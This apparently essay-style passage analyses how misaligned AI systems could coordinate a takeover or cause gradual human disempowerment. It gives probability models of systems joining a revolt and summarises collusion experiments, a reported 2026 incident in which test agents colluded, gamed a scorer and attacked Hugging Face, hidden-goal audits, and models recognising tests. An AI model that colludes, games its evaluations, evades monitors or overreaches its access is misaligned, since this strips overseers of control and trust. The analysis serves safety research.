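He compared them to national leaders. If every leader in the world launched a coup on the same day, the world might not recover, but he argued that this is very unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate closely and make commitments that would still bind them afterwards. AI systems could have the same problem. A system that helped overthrow a government would also remove the courts that enforced its contracts, and its former partners might then take what it had.

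Wei Dai replied that such a failure could happen without especially strong coordination or commitments, and gave the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders became independent rulers at around the same time. Asialink's *The return of the warlords* (2023) describes a decade and a half in which local armies ruled separate regions and their leaders kept forming alliances that fell apart. Constitutional government collapsed even though these commanders cooperated poorly. AI systems might likewise end human control without trusting one another, if enough of them stopped obeying at about the same time.

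The warlord example also gives Ngo's side some support, because the warlords spent much of their strength fighting one another for tax revenue. If AI systems also fought one another, people might be able to recover some control by playing them off against each other, but would first have to live through the fighting.

Wei Dai thought that most leaders today, especially in rich democracies, don't launch coups because they don't see how a coup would further their values more than the power they already have. This applies the earlier comparison between the value of good behaviour and the value of a takeover to many actors at once. A well-treated AI system might resemble a comfortable president, but one that expected people to replace it next year might be more like a general whose government was falling apart.

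### Companies and countries

Ngo then narrowed the question to whether some set of systems could cause a catastrophe, benefit from it, and coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

He didn't explain why, but there are at least two plausible reasons. The world has far more large companies than countries, so a plot among companies would need more members, and any of them could report it. Companies also operate under governments that can arrest their directors and freeze their bank accounts, whereas no one has that kind of power over a large country.

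Wei Dai asked whether Ngo expected AI systems to eventually become able to coordinate in this way if nobody solved alignment. Ngo answered that they probably would, but that he was pretty uncertain. He said it would depend on whether attacking was easier than defending, how many of the powerful systems were mostly aligned, how willing the others were to gamble, how they governed themselves, and how compatible their preferences were with human ones.

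The systems might also never revolt. Wei Dai pointed out that systems that expected to end up with nearly everything anyway would have no reason to "rock the boat" by taking what little people had left. People would then lose control without a catastrophe, much as in slow drift, except that the systems would have been seeking influence all along.

### How separate systems could act at once

AI systems could talk to one another to agree on a time to act and divide up the work, but any system they approached might report them. Suppose one system has to recruit six others, and any that refuses reports the plot. If each accepts with probability 0.9, the chance of recruiting all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each accepts with probability 0.5, the chance is less than 2%. A few loyal systems could therefore protect people quite well, provided somebody read their reports and acted on them.

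A crisis could have a similar effect even if the systems exchanged no messages. Everybody can see a war or a national blackout, so each system learns that people are vulnerable and that the other systems know it.

For example, suppose there are ten systems and at least seven must join for a takeover to succeed. As before, continued good behaviour is worth 30% as much to a system as a successful takeover, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. A system therefore gains by joining if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that at least six of the other nine will join. If it thinks each of them has a 50% chance of joining, independently of the rest, that chance is 25%, so it keeps behaving well. If a crisis raises its estimate for each system to 60%, the chance becomes 48%, so it joins.

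The other nine face the same choice, and each system does best by doing what it expects the rest to do, whether that is staying loyal or revolting. A fairly small change in expectations could therefore turn all ten from loyal to disloyal. So Ngo could be right about national leaders in ordinary times and Wei Dai right about Chinese generals, even if both groups wanted much the same things. The example probably understates the pressure to join, because it assumes that a loyal system would keep its position even if the takeover succeeded.

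Copies of a single model might be able to act together without exchanging messages or waiting for a crisis. If they reason alike, each can estimate what the others will do by working out what it would do itself. A monitor that looked only for suspicious messages would miss this coordination. But copies in different jobs have different instructions and see different evidence, so they would rarely make exactly the same decisions. They might also have different goals, and a copy that pursued only its own task would have no reason to help the others, even if it could predict what they would do.

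### Ten systems

Whether systems decide separately or alike matters a great deal. Suppose ten systems each hold 6% of a country's critical functions, people hold the rest, and a takeover requires 40%. Six systems would hold only 36%, so at least seven must join.

If a takeover needs at least seven of ten AI systems to join, and each joins independently with probability 0.5, the chance of a takeover is about 17% (176 of 1,024 equally likely combinations). If the ten are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 50%.

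Both chances fall when each system is more trustworthy, but the chance for independent systems falls much faster. When each system joins with probability 0.5, ten copies are about three times as likely to succeed as ten independent systems. At 0.2, copies are more than 200 times as likely to succeed, because they still succeed 20% of the time while independent systems succeed less than 0.1% of the time. When each system is very likely to join, copies are slightly safer. At 0.8, the chance of success is 80% for copies and 88% for independent systems.

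More delegation can make up for a lack of coordination. In the table below, as before, each system joins with probability 0.5 and a takeover requires 40%.

| Share held by each system | Total held by AI | Systems that must join | Chance if they decide independently | Chance if they are copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 40% | 10 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 8 | 5% | 50% |
| 6% | 60% | 7 | 17% | 50% |
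| 7% | 70% | 6 | 38% | 50% |
| 8% | 80% | 5 | 62% | 50% |

Copies pose the full danger as soon as AI holds 40% in total, while independent systems don't become as dangerous until AI holds between 70% and 80%. On these numbers, a country that used independent systems could delegate nearly twice as much for the same risk.

The number of systems also matters, as Ngo's contrast between companies and countries suggests. If three systems hold 20% each, any two are enough, and the chance is 50% even if they decide independently. If a hundred systems hold 0.6% each, 67 must join, and the chance falls below one in 2,000. But if those hundred are copies of one model, the chance returns to 50%, because adding copies doesn't add independent decisions.

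A government could respond by limiting how much any one model controls. If five of the ten systems used one model and five used another, neither group could reach 40% alone, and the chance of both joining would be 25%. The 25% figure assumes the two models act independently. Models from different developers might still act alike if they were trained on similar data, or if the same crisis led both to join.

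In all these examples, each system has an assumed probability of joining. Nobody knows what that probability would be for real systems in critical functions, but there is some evidence about whether existing models join secret alliances when they get the chance.

### Experiments with secret alliances

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve language models an unfair advantage in two four-player games. In one, a card game, players bluffed and challenged one another's bluffs. In the other, players collected apples but also had to clean a shared river so that more apples would grow. The advantage was either a private channel to one other player or secret hints for the pair, such as never challenging a partner's bluff. The offer described the advantage as secret and unfair to the other players, and models could refuse it without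 penalty.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often acknowledging in their explanations that this was unfair. When four of the smaller models then played using the tools, the allied pairs coordinated against the other players and created lasting score gaps.

But a willing model still needed its partner to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, yet only 30% of the private channels and 3% of the hint-sharing alliances it proposed went ahead. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 23% and 5%. Both models often invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every time. This is similar to the recruitment example, except that a refusal in the games didn't alert anyone.

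The refusals also depended on wording. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B turned down the openly unfair offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. A recruiter that made its plan sound innocent might therefore get help from a system that would have refused an honest description.

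These were competitive games, so the models may only have been trying to win. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still accepted every private channel. The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accepted or refused as before. Accepting an unfair hint in a card game is also very different from joining a revolt, so the acceptance rates are poor estimates of the probability in the ten-system example.

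Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, tested teams of agents that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as dividing up software jobs and arranging hospital transfers. The agents first discussed a plan, and then each chose its actions. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel but did not tell them to collude.

To describe the result, Nakamura and colleagues treat an agent as if it were maximising

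(1 − λ) × (the team's goal) + λ × (the pair's own goal).

At λ = 0 the agent is fully cooperative, and at λ = 1 it ignores the team. "Unprompted collusion" means that the instructions correspond to λ = 0 but the pair behaves as if λ were higher. To detect it, the researchers calculated whether the pair's actions had gained them an advantage and had another AI model judge their messages. Most of the nineteen models showed some unprompted collusion.

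The unprompted private messages may have been less sinister than they sound. In one, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid doing the same one. Two people with each other's phone numbers might coordinate this way, and the rest of the team could still end up slightly worse off.

Some agents also engaged in "collusion on paper", where their messages contained plans to collude but they then often chose ordinary actions. Possible reasons include poor coordination and having no workable way to carry out the plan. So AI agents might fail to act together even when they have explicitly planned to.

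### The attack on Hugging Face

In both experiments, the researchers supplied the private channel. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found one themselves, and hundreds of them used it to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the events of 7 to 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

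OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a particular program using a particular flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Some of these agents looked for a way to cheat and, in the process, discovered that they could exchange messages.

Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined it. Some did not, including one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out.

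The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its answer by the wrong method. Stealing the answers to their tasks was not their main aim, because they had already found a way to produce them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

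Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result. Recruiters sought out agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. These agents were trying to get a good score, yet they sacrificed their own chances for the group. This is surprising because Redwood Research has suggested that fitness-seeking copies might have little reason to help one another.

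They were also fairly well organised. One agent directed projects involving hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents developed rules for claiming a job, putting it on hold or vetoing it, though these didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another expressed alarm that somebody had apparently changed its work during a hold. Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that an agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, however long it ran.

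About 95% of the agents were instances of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. One would expect this if copies tend to act alike, but the effect of shared reasoning can't be separated from the effect of the messages in this incident. The agents also had similar tasks and the same reason to cheat. Training may have contributed, since one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

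The incident is strong evidence against the idea that large-scale cooperation would be too difficult for AI agents, but much weaker evidence against Ngo's objection, which concerned systems with a lot to lose. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and expected to fail unless they cheated, so the value of continued good behaviour was close to zero for them. A system that ran a national power grid and expected to go on running it would have a much stronger reason to refuse to join.

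The agents also showed little sign of wanting lasting influence. They gained a lot of access, but used it to pursue a score on a test that would soon end. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, some of the remaining agents decided to wait for their access to return, or told the others that it had stopped working. This behavior is very different from the patience of Christiano's influence-seeking systems.

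This conclusion is tentative because the investigation was narrow. It did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training. It also left out earlier unauthorised message boards, which agents had used in training since May, and a break-in at OpenAI itself that continued after 13 July. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

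Cotra was much more worried than the agents' stated motives alone would suggest. Writing separately after the investigation, Cotra argued that if such groups made another jump in scale, ambition and deceptiveness, agents could maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then bring newer, more capable models into it as the company handed more of its work to AI. On this view, agents that began by cheating on tests could acquire lasting influence because it helped them keep cheating, even if they never wanted it for its own sake.

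The incident also suggests that AI systems acting together might take more power than people have handed them. OpenAI had not put these agents in charge of anything that society depended on, yet they reached another company's servers by combining their efforts. In the ten-system example, cooperation only pools the power that people have already handed over. If real systems could also take more, a level of delegation that is safe when they act separately could be unsafe when they act together, even if their combined share looked too small for a takeover.

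Still, people recovered control fairly easily. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face could lock out the rest because its staff still controlled its servers. Shutting agents down and locking them out would both be much harder if a group of cooperating systems already ran the target organisation's communications and security.

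## Which failure is harder to detect

Hugging Face could lock the agents out only once its staff knew they were there. To catch a failure in time, people have to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, and agree to act. A hospital might notice that more patients are dying after surgery and trace the deaths to a faulty machine, but patients are no safer if the board refuses to pay for a new one.

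People have many chances to notice slow drift, but it is hard for them to agree on what they have seen. An influence-seeking system may show no signs for years, though there is much less to argue about once someone catches it.

### How New York's crime figures went wrong

The New York City police are a real counterpart to the invented force that minimised reported crime. In 1994 they introduced CompStat, which maps reported crime and makes local commanders answer for their figures at regular meetings. The department later advertised a fall of almost 80% in major crimes since 1990.

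Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, investigated how far officers had manipulated those figures. In March 2012 they emailed an anonymous survey to 4,069 retired officers, received 1,962 replies and analysed 1,770. They asked whether the officer had personal knowledge of anyone changing crime reports to make the numbers look better than they were. Officers also rated the pressure they had felt from management, from 1 (least) to 10 (most).

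| Year of retirement | Knew of altered reports | Pressure to downgrade major crimes | Pressure to report accurately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1981–1993, before CompStat | 30.3% | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 5.63 | 5.28 |

One officer described how a robbery became a theft and an assault, which counted as two minor offences. Another said thefts had turned into "lost property".

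Knowledge of altered reports barely rose in CompStat's first eight years and then jumped. Eterno and colleagues suggest that the system worked well at first, but that further reductions became harder and harder to achieve once reported crime had fallen by more than 60%. This resembles the proxy models, in which optimisation helps before it does harm. Someone who evaluated CompStat in 2001 might therefore have found a fairly healthy system and recommended it to other cities.

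The survey has weaknesses. Officers in the earliest group were recalling events at least 18 years old, so some of the increase may reflect fresher memories. Some officers may have heard about the changes second-hand. The percentages are also of officers, not reports, so they don't show how much crime the police hid.

The Manhattan Institute's *Compstat and Its Enemies* defends the system against an earlier survey by Eterno and Silverman, in which 157 of 309 retired captains said they were aware of changes to crime reports. Awareness of a change is weak evidence of fraud, because supervisors also correct honest mistakes. The 2012 question largely avoids this problem because it was about changes that made the numbers look better than they were.

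New York took a long time to find out that its police were downgrading crimes. Two police unions said so publicly in 2004. The next year, the head of a city anti-corruption commission resigned after the police refused to show him their crime reports and the mayor would not overrule them. Officer Adrian Schoolcraft secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who wouldn't return to the station, and the department punished him for speaking out.

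Morganteen (2013) reports that the police commissioner ordered a review in early 2011, as pressure grew over the recordings and over Eterno and Silverman's research. The review appeared in 2013 and covered only the department's auditing system, not the crime reports themselves. The commissioner said the department would follow its recommendations. CompStat had existed for ten years before the unions complained publicly, and for 19 before the department agreed that it should change anything.

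Hospital figures, which the police did not control, also suggested a problem. Emergency-room visits for assault in the city rose 90%, from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline. Hospital figures can rise for other reasons, such as a change in how staff record injuries. The national survey of crime victims was less useful because it had funding problems and victims rarely know how the police have classified what they reported.

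People therefore learned about the manipulation from hospitals and from officers willing to talk. Both sources could disappear under slow drift. If AI systems also kept the hospital records and had their own targets to meet, recorded assaults might fall in police and hospital records at the same time. An automated police force would have no retired officers to survey.

Clarke similarly worried that tampering with a measure would be harder to detect in current AI systems, which are harder to interpret than most human institutions. Outsiders can partly understand those institutions, so people who tamper with a measure tend to get caught, as happened with CompStat. Rohin Shah replied that researchers can already examine an AI system much more closely than a human brain, so replacing individual workers with AI shouldn't make tampering much harder to find. He accepted that a single AI system replacing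 a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution.

Another commenter thought replacing even one person with AI could make a difference. People can more easily learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because they can ask the editor. Newer AI systems can also answer questions about their decisions, but if training rewarded explanations that people found convincing, their answers could be another proxy.

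### Measuring human influence

It is much harder to find a good measure of how much influence people have over their society than to count assaults in a city, which can be done in at least two ways. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several indicators. Governments could measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They could also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much widely consumed culture people still create. The website *Tracking AI Influence* already collects similar indicators.

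These figures could show rapid change without showing whether it was bad. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code haven't necessarily lost any power, and many will be glad of the help. It suggests testing the human overseers instead, by sending them AI decisions they ought to reject and seeing whether they approve them. A bank, for example, could add some obviously bad loans to those its loan officers review.

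One reply to that proposal is that oversight can also fail after the overseer spots the problem. The organisation may respond slowly, or prefer not to respond because it fears liability. Seeding the pile with bad loans would show whether the officers noticed them, but not whether the bank would act on a real warning.

Moon and Boudreaux treat decisions as the work of coalitions and propose metrics for how power shifts among them, partly to identify the point beyond which the shift could become irreversible. An invented example shows what a measure of this general kind could reveal. Suppose a nine-member city council decides by majority. If each member votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, each has a 27% chance of casting a deciding vote. If three members instead always follow the same AI adviser, their combined votes decide the outcome 78% of the time, and each of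 the other six is decisive only 16% of the time. People still hold every seat, so a count of human councillors would show no change.

To make that calculation, though, someone has to know that the three members are following the adviser rather than simply agreeing with it. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, described this difficulty in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. To measure a group's influence, researchers have to define what the group wants and work out what would have happened if it had wanted something else. When voters get the tax cut they asked for, they may have caused it, or the government may have been planning it all along.

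Duvenaud said that the chief executive of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Metaculus lists three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for very capable AI by 2030, and threats to American democracy, but none on disempowerment. The closest is the AI Diffusion Index, but its 21 questions are about how quickly society will take up AI, so it has the same problem as the other adoption figures.

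*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that any assessment of human agency involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, so even a good index would leave those questions open. The paper also separates how much influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it permanently. The size of a fall in the index may not reveal that chance, because people could still be able to recover everything after a fall of half but lose their last means of recovering during a slight one.

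### Disempowerment in real conversations

The largest study of disempowerment so far, *Who's in Charge?*, concerns individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. These date from one week in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*. Software rated and grouped the conversations without showing anyone the users' messages. It looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: distorting their picture of reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that depended on their values.

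Severe cases were rare. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports distorted reality in 1 in 1,300 conversations and distorted action in 1 in 6,000. At those rates, a million conversations would include about 770 severe cases of distorted reality and 170 of distorted action. Some users asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and appeared to send them almost word for word. A few later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

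The researchers also examined conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common, especially after May 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. A different mix of users may have left feedback over time, or people may have come to trust AI more.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up from users more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers roughly as people would so that developers can train AI on the scores. Developers had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

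This is a small version of the problem with slow drift. Approval is a proxy for whether a conversation helped, and here approval was higher where the risk of harm was higher. A developer who relied on approval would see good results, and so would most of the users who might otherwise have complained.

But the study is only weak evidence that drift is under way. It measured only the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did afterwards or what they really value. It also judged each conversation separately, and most of the risk was in personal matters such as relationships and health. People could rely on Claude in those matters and still vote, strike and argue with the council as before.

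### Searching for a hidden goal

An influence-seeking system may do its job well for years, and independent statistics would show that it does. People have to examine the system itself to notice anything wrong.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could detect a model's hidden goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring software used in its training would rate highly, including things that nobody had rewarded it for. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, using the model's internal workings, behaviour and training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

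The result is encouraging for AI companies, which have full access to their own models, but less so for a government or customer that can only use the finished product. The task may also have been easier than finding a real influence-seeking system, because the researchers had planted the goal through training documents that the successful teams could search. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

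Another approach is to give a model opportunities to misbehave and count how often it does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time across 26 evaluations. The rate fell to 0.4% after o3 was trained to reason about rules against such behaviour.

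Some of that improvement may not carry over to real use. The models often reasoned that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less common. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the drop in covert actions.

Models can often recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on ordinary chats, which is worrying because an AI running a power grid would be an agent. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at recognising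 tests.

This makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, although it doesn't show that the models had a lasting plan to gain influence. A person may also drive more carefully with an examiner in the car without plotting anything. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous hidden goal, and an audit finds such a goal 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has a 15% chance of having the goal, down from 20%. If the audit finds it 75% of the time, the chance falls to 6%. If every model with a hidden goal recognises the audit and behaves well throughout, the chance stays at 20%, because passing provides no information.

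### Auditing ten systems

Audits of several systems can reveal much more, provided they don't all miss for the same reason. Take the ten systems from the earlier takeover example and suppose that all of them are influence-seeking. An audit catches each one with probability 0.3. If the audits succeed or fail independently, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%.

If the ten are copies that stand or fall together, the chance is only 30%.

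This adds to the case for using different models in critical functions, but catching one system doesn't make the other nine safe. In the earlier example, a takeover needed at least seven of the ten systems, so auditors would have to catch at least four to prevent it by removal alone. The chance of that is 35% with independent systems, hardly better than the 30% with copies, where auditors catch either all ten or none. In both cases they catch three systems on average.

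With independent systems, people are therefore almost certain to be warned, but it is much less certain that they will be rescued. The warning is useful if the country then takes the other systems out of service or investigates them much more thoroughly, but it would be of little use if officials replaced the one bad system, announced that the audit had worked, and left the rest in place.

Repeated audits of a single model might make up for a lack of variety if their results are independent. Ten such audits, each with a 30% chance of success, would also have a 97% chance of at least one success. But if the model passes because it can recognise an audit, the tenth may add very little to the first. Auditors would need methods with different weaknesses, such as examining the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

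### Whether there would be warning shots

A visible accident might persuade people who would ignore an audit report, but it is unclear whether influence-seeking systems would cause such an accident early enough for people to respond.

AI systems that are more badly misaligned may cause more accidents, and more violent ones. A police system that minimises reported crime would have a strong reason to prevent a riot, but one with an unrelated goal might not. The accidents might also look different. A factory system built to maximise good reports might fake its accounts, whereas an influence-seeking one might seize equipment and fight anyone who tried to switch it off.

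This argument assumes that companies start using the systems before the systems can foresee that misbehaviour would get them shut down. That is plausible, since a company has a reason to sell a system as soon as it is profitable. But a system that planned far enough ahead would predict that people would probably catch it, and would wait. In Christiano's example of a factory that colludes with its auditors, the factory's AI and the auditors' AI might then both keep honest books for years, giving people no warning.

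Medium-sized accidents could also be rare because people stop the small ones, as Christiano suggested in *What failure looks like*. Suppose a bank's software blocks every suspicious transfer that an AI system attempts. Small thefts never succeed, so customers and politicians never hear of them. The first theft to succeed may be by a system that has become capable enough to take everything.

These predictions are compatible if they apply at different times. Early systems that act on short-term opportunities could cause many accidents, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and later systems could cause very few. But accidents would also become rare if developers had solved the problem. Suppose people think there is a 70% chance that the latest fixes worked and a 30% chance that they only taught the systems to hide. If a quiet year is equally likely either way, the odds are still 70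 to 30 after one, though most people would probably feel safer.

The most dangerous case may be one where fixes work on weaker systems but fail on stronger ones, because each success would give people more confidence to hand over functions that they couldn't easily take back. If no fixes worked, accidents would keep getting worse, and governments might stop companies from using the systems. Fixes that worked on systems of every capability would prevent a catastrophe.

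Accidents can also start a disempowerment spiral. If an AI adviser misled a government into a disastrous policy, or automated weapons attacked a city, the survivors would know there was a problem, but they might have weaker institutions and less trust in one another.

Slow AI progress could let people ignore the warnings. Clarke thinks people might have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had appeared more quickly. But very fast AI progress could mean that the first warning arrives with the catastrophe. Clarke is very uncertain about the balance, but leans toward thinking that faster is worse, because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed. One suggestion is to describe in advance what early warnings would look like, so that people can't explain each one away after it happens.

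### How early and how clear

Slow drift begins with real benefits, so the early evidence may be misleading. Duvenaud expects cheaper goods, much better services and politicians who seem to represent their voters better. Anyone who objected at that stage would be arguing against these benefits on the basis of a prediction.

Noticing the change may not help people agree on a response, either. Duvenaud compares people in an AI economy to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but still mostly failed to share in the new wealth. (By his account they ended up only slightly poorer in absolute terms, so the comparison fits a loss of relative influence better than outright ruin.)

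| Task | Slow proxy drift | Influence-seeking failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Possible early, if people keep independent measures and insiders can speak | Possible early only through an audit or a clumsy accident |
| Finding the cause | Slow, because many systems and institutions contribute | Feasible with full access to the model, at least for planted goals |
| Agreeing to act | Hard throughout, because many people really are better off | Easier after a confirmed discovery, but perhaps impossible to act on after a takeover begins |

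If people relied only on what they could see in everyday life, influence-seeking failure would be much harder to detect in time. Drift produces years of complaints, odd statistics and regretful users before it becomes permanent. A patient influence-seeking system might show no visible signs until the day it acted, and the clear evidence that followed would come too late to be of much use.

Audits could reverse this order. A company can examine a model for a hidden goal before giving it any tasks, but nobody can observe drift until people rely on AI and the proxies have had time to go wrong. Officials would also find it much easier to decide what to do about a confirmed hidden goal in a model about to run a power grid than about twenty years of disputed crime figures. But the audits would have to work on capable models with goals nobody planted, and results so far don't show that they do.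 For now, influence-seeking failure is probably harder to notice before it becomes irreversible, though drift is harder to prove to people who benefit from it.

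## How much had been handed to AI by late 2026

By December 2026 people had handed a great deal of work to AI but much less authority. Most statistics on AI use don't separate the two. A firm counts as a user of AI whether the software drafts one letter a week or approves every payment, so the number of such firms roughly measures how widely AI is used but not how much authority it has. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep up with the technology. A few individual cases are better documented, and they differ widely in how much the AI decides.

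### Storms, trades and code

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools, but human forecasters still make the final call, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The model only advises, but its advice is highly critical because people use the forecast to decide whether to leave their homes. The center could go back to earlier models, but it would lose roughly a day of warning, since the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average about as good as those models' two-day ones.

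Slow proxy drift is unlikely in storm forecasting, because forecasts can be checked against whether the storm reaches the coast, and the model can't affect the storm to improve its score. If the model keeps getting better, forecasters may come to follow it almost automatically, which would give it a lot of informal authority, but they would soon notice if it got worse.

Automated trading is roughly the reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actions by customers' AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Claude rated the actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. If they were, the agents had nearly full authority over something that wasn't very critical, because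 an owner who loses money can switch the agent off without stopping anything else from working.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and no other field for more than a few percent. Agents that deployed fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. Software may matter more than its share of the actions would indicate, since banks and hospitals run on it. Switching off a coding agent also leaves its code in place, so its bad decisions may affect a company long afterward.

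### How closely people supervise agents

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring about individual actions, but it doesn't show whether people could take back the whole function. An office can stop using an agent even after it has sent a thousand emails that can't be recalled. A company might find it harder to take back its programming if no one there still understands the program, even if a programmer could undo any single edit.

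People also supervised complex tasks less. They were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong. That is a sensible way to manage a competent assistant, but it only works for problems people can notice.

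The typical stretch of uninterrupted work stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Growing trust among regular users is another likely cause. People therefore already give more authority to systems that behave well, much as in Christiano's influence-seeking story, whatever the systems' motives.

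These figures cover one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, so they are probably out of date. They rely on Claude's judgement of what was happening, and they can't include checks that people made afterwards. They also count actions, so an agent that edits a file 500 times counts for much more than one that makes a single payment.

### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic has handed over much more of its own work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). By September the share was over 90%, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

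The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of AI's authority, because engineers still direct and review the work. It also exaggerates how broadly AI has taken over the work. A writer on Redwood Research's blog guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A commenter on the same blog objected to measuring the fraction of work done by AI, because having AI changes what work a company does. For example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors in April 2026, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, the company would probably have left many of those errors unfixed.

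A better measure is how much of the research AI leads, meaning that AI does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reports that in August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, collaborated on more than 90%, and worked fully autonomously on none of it.

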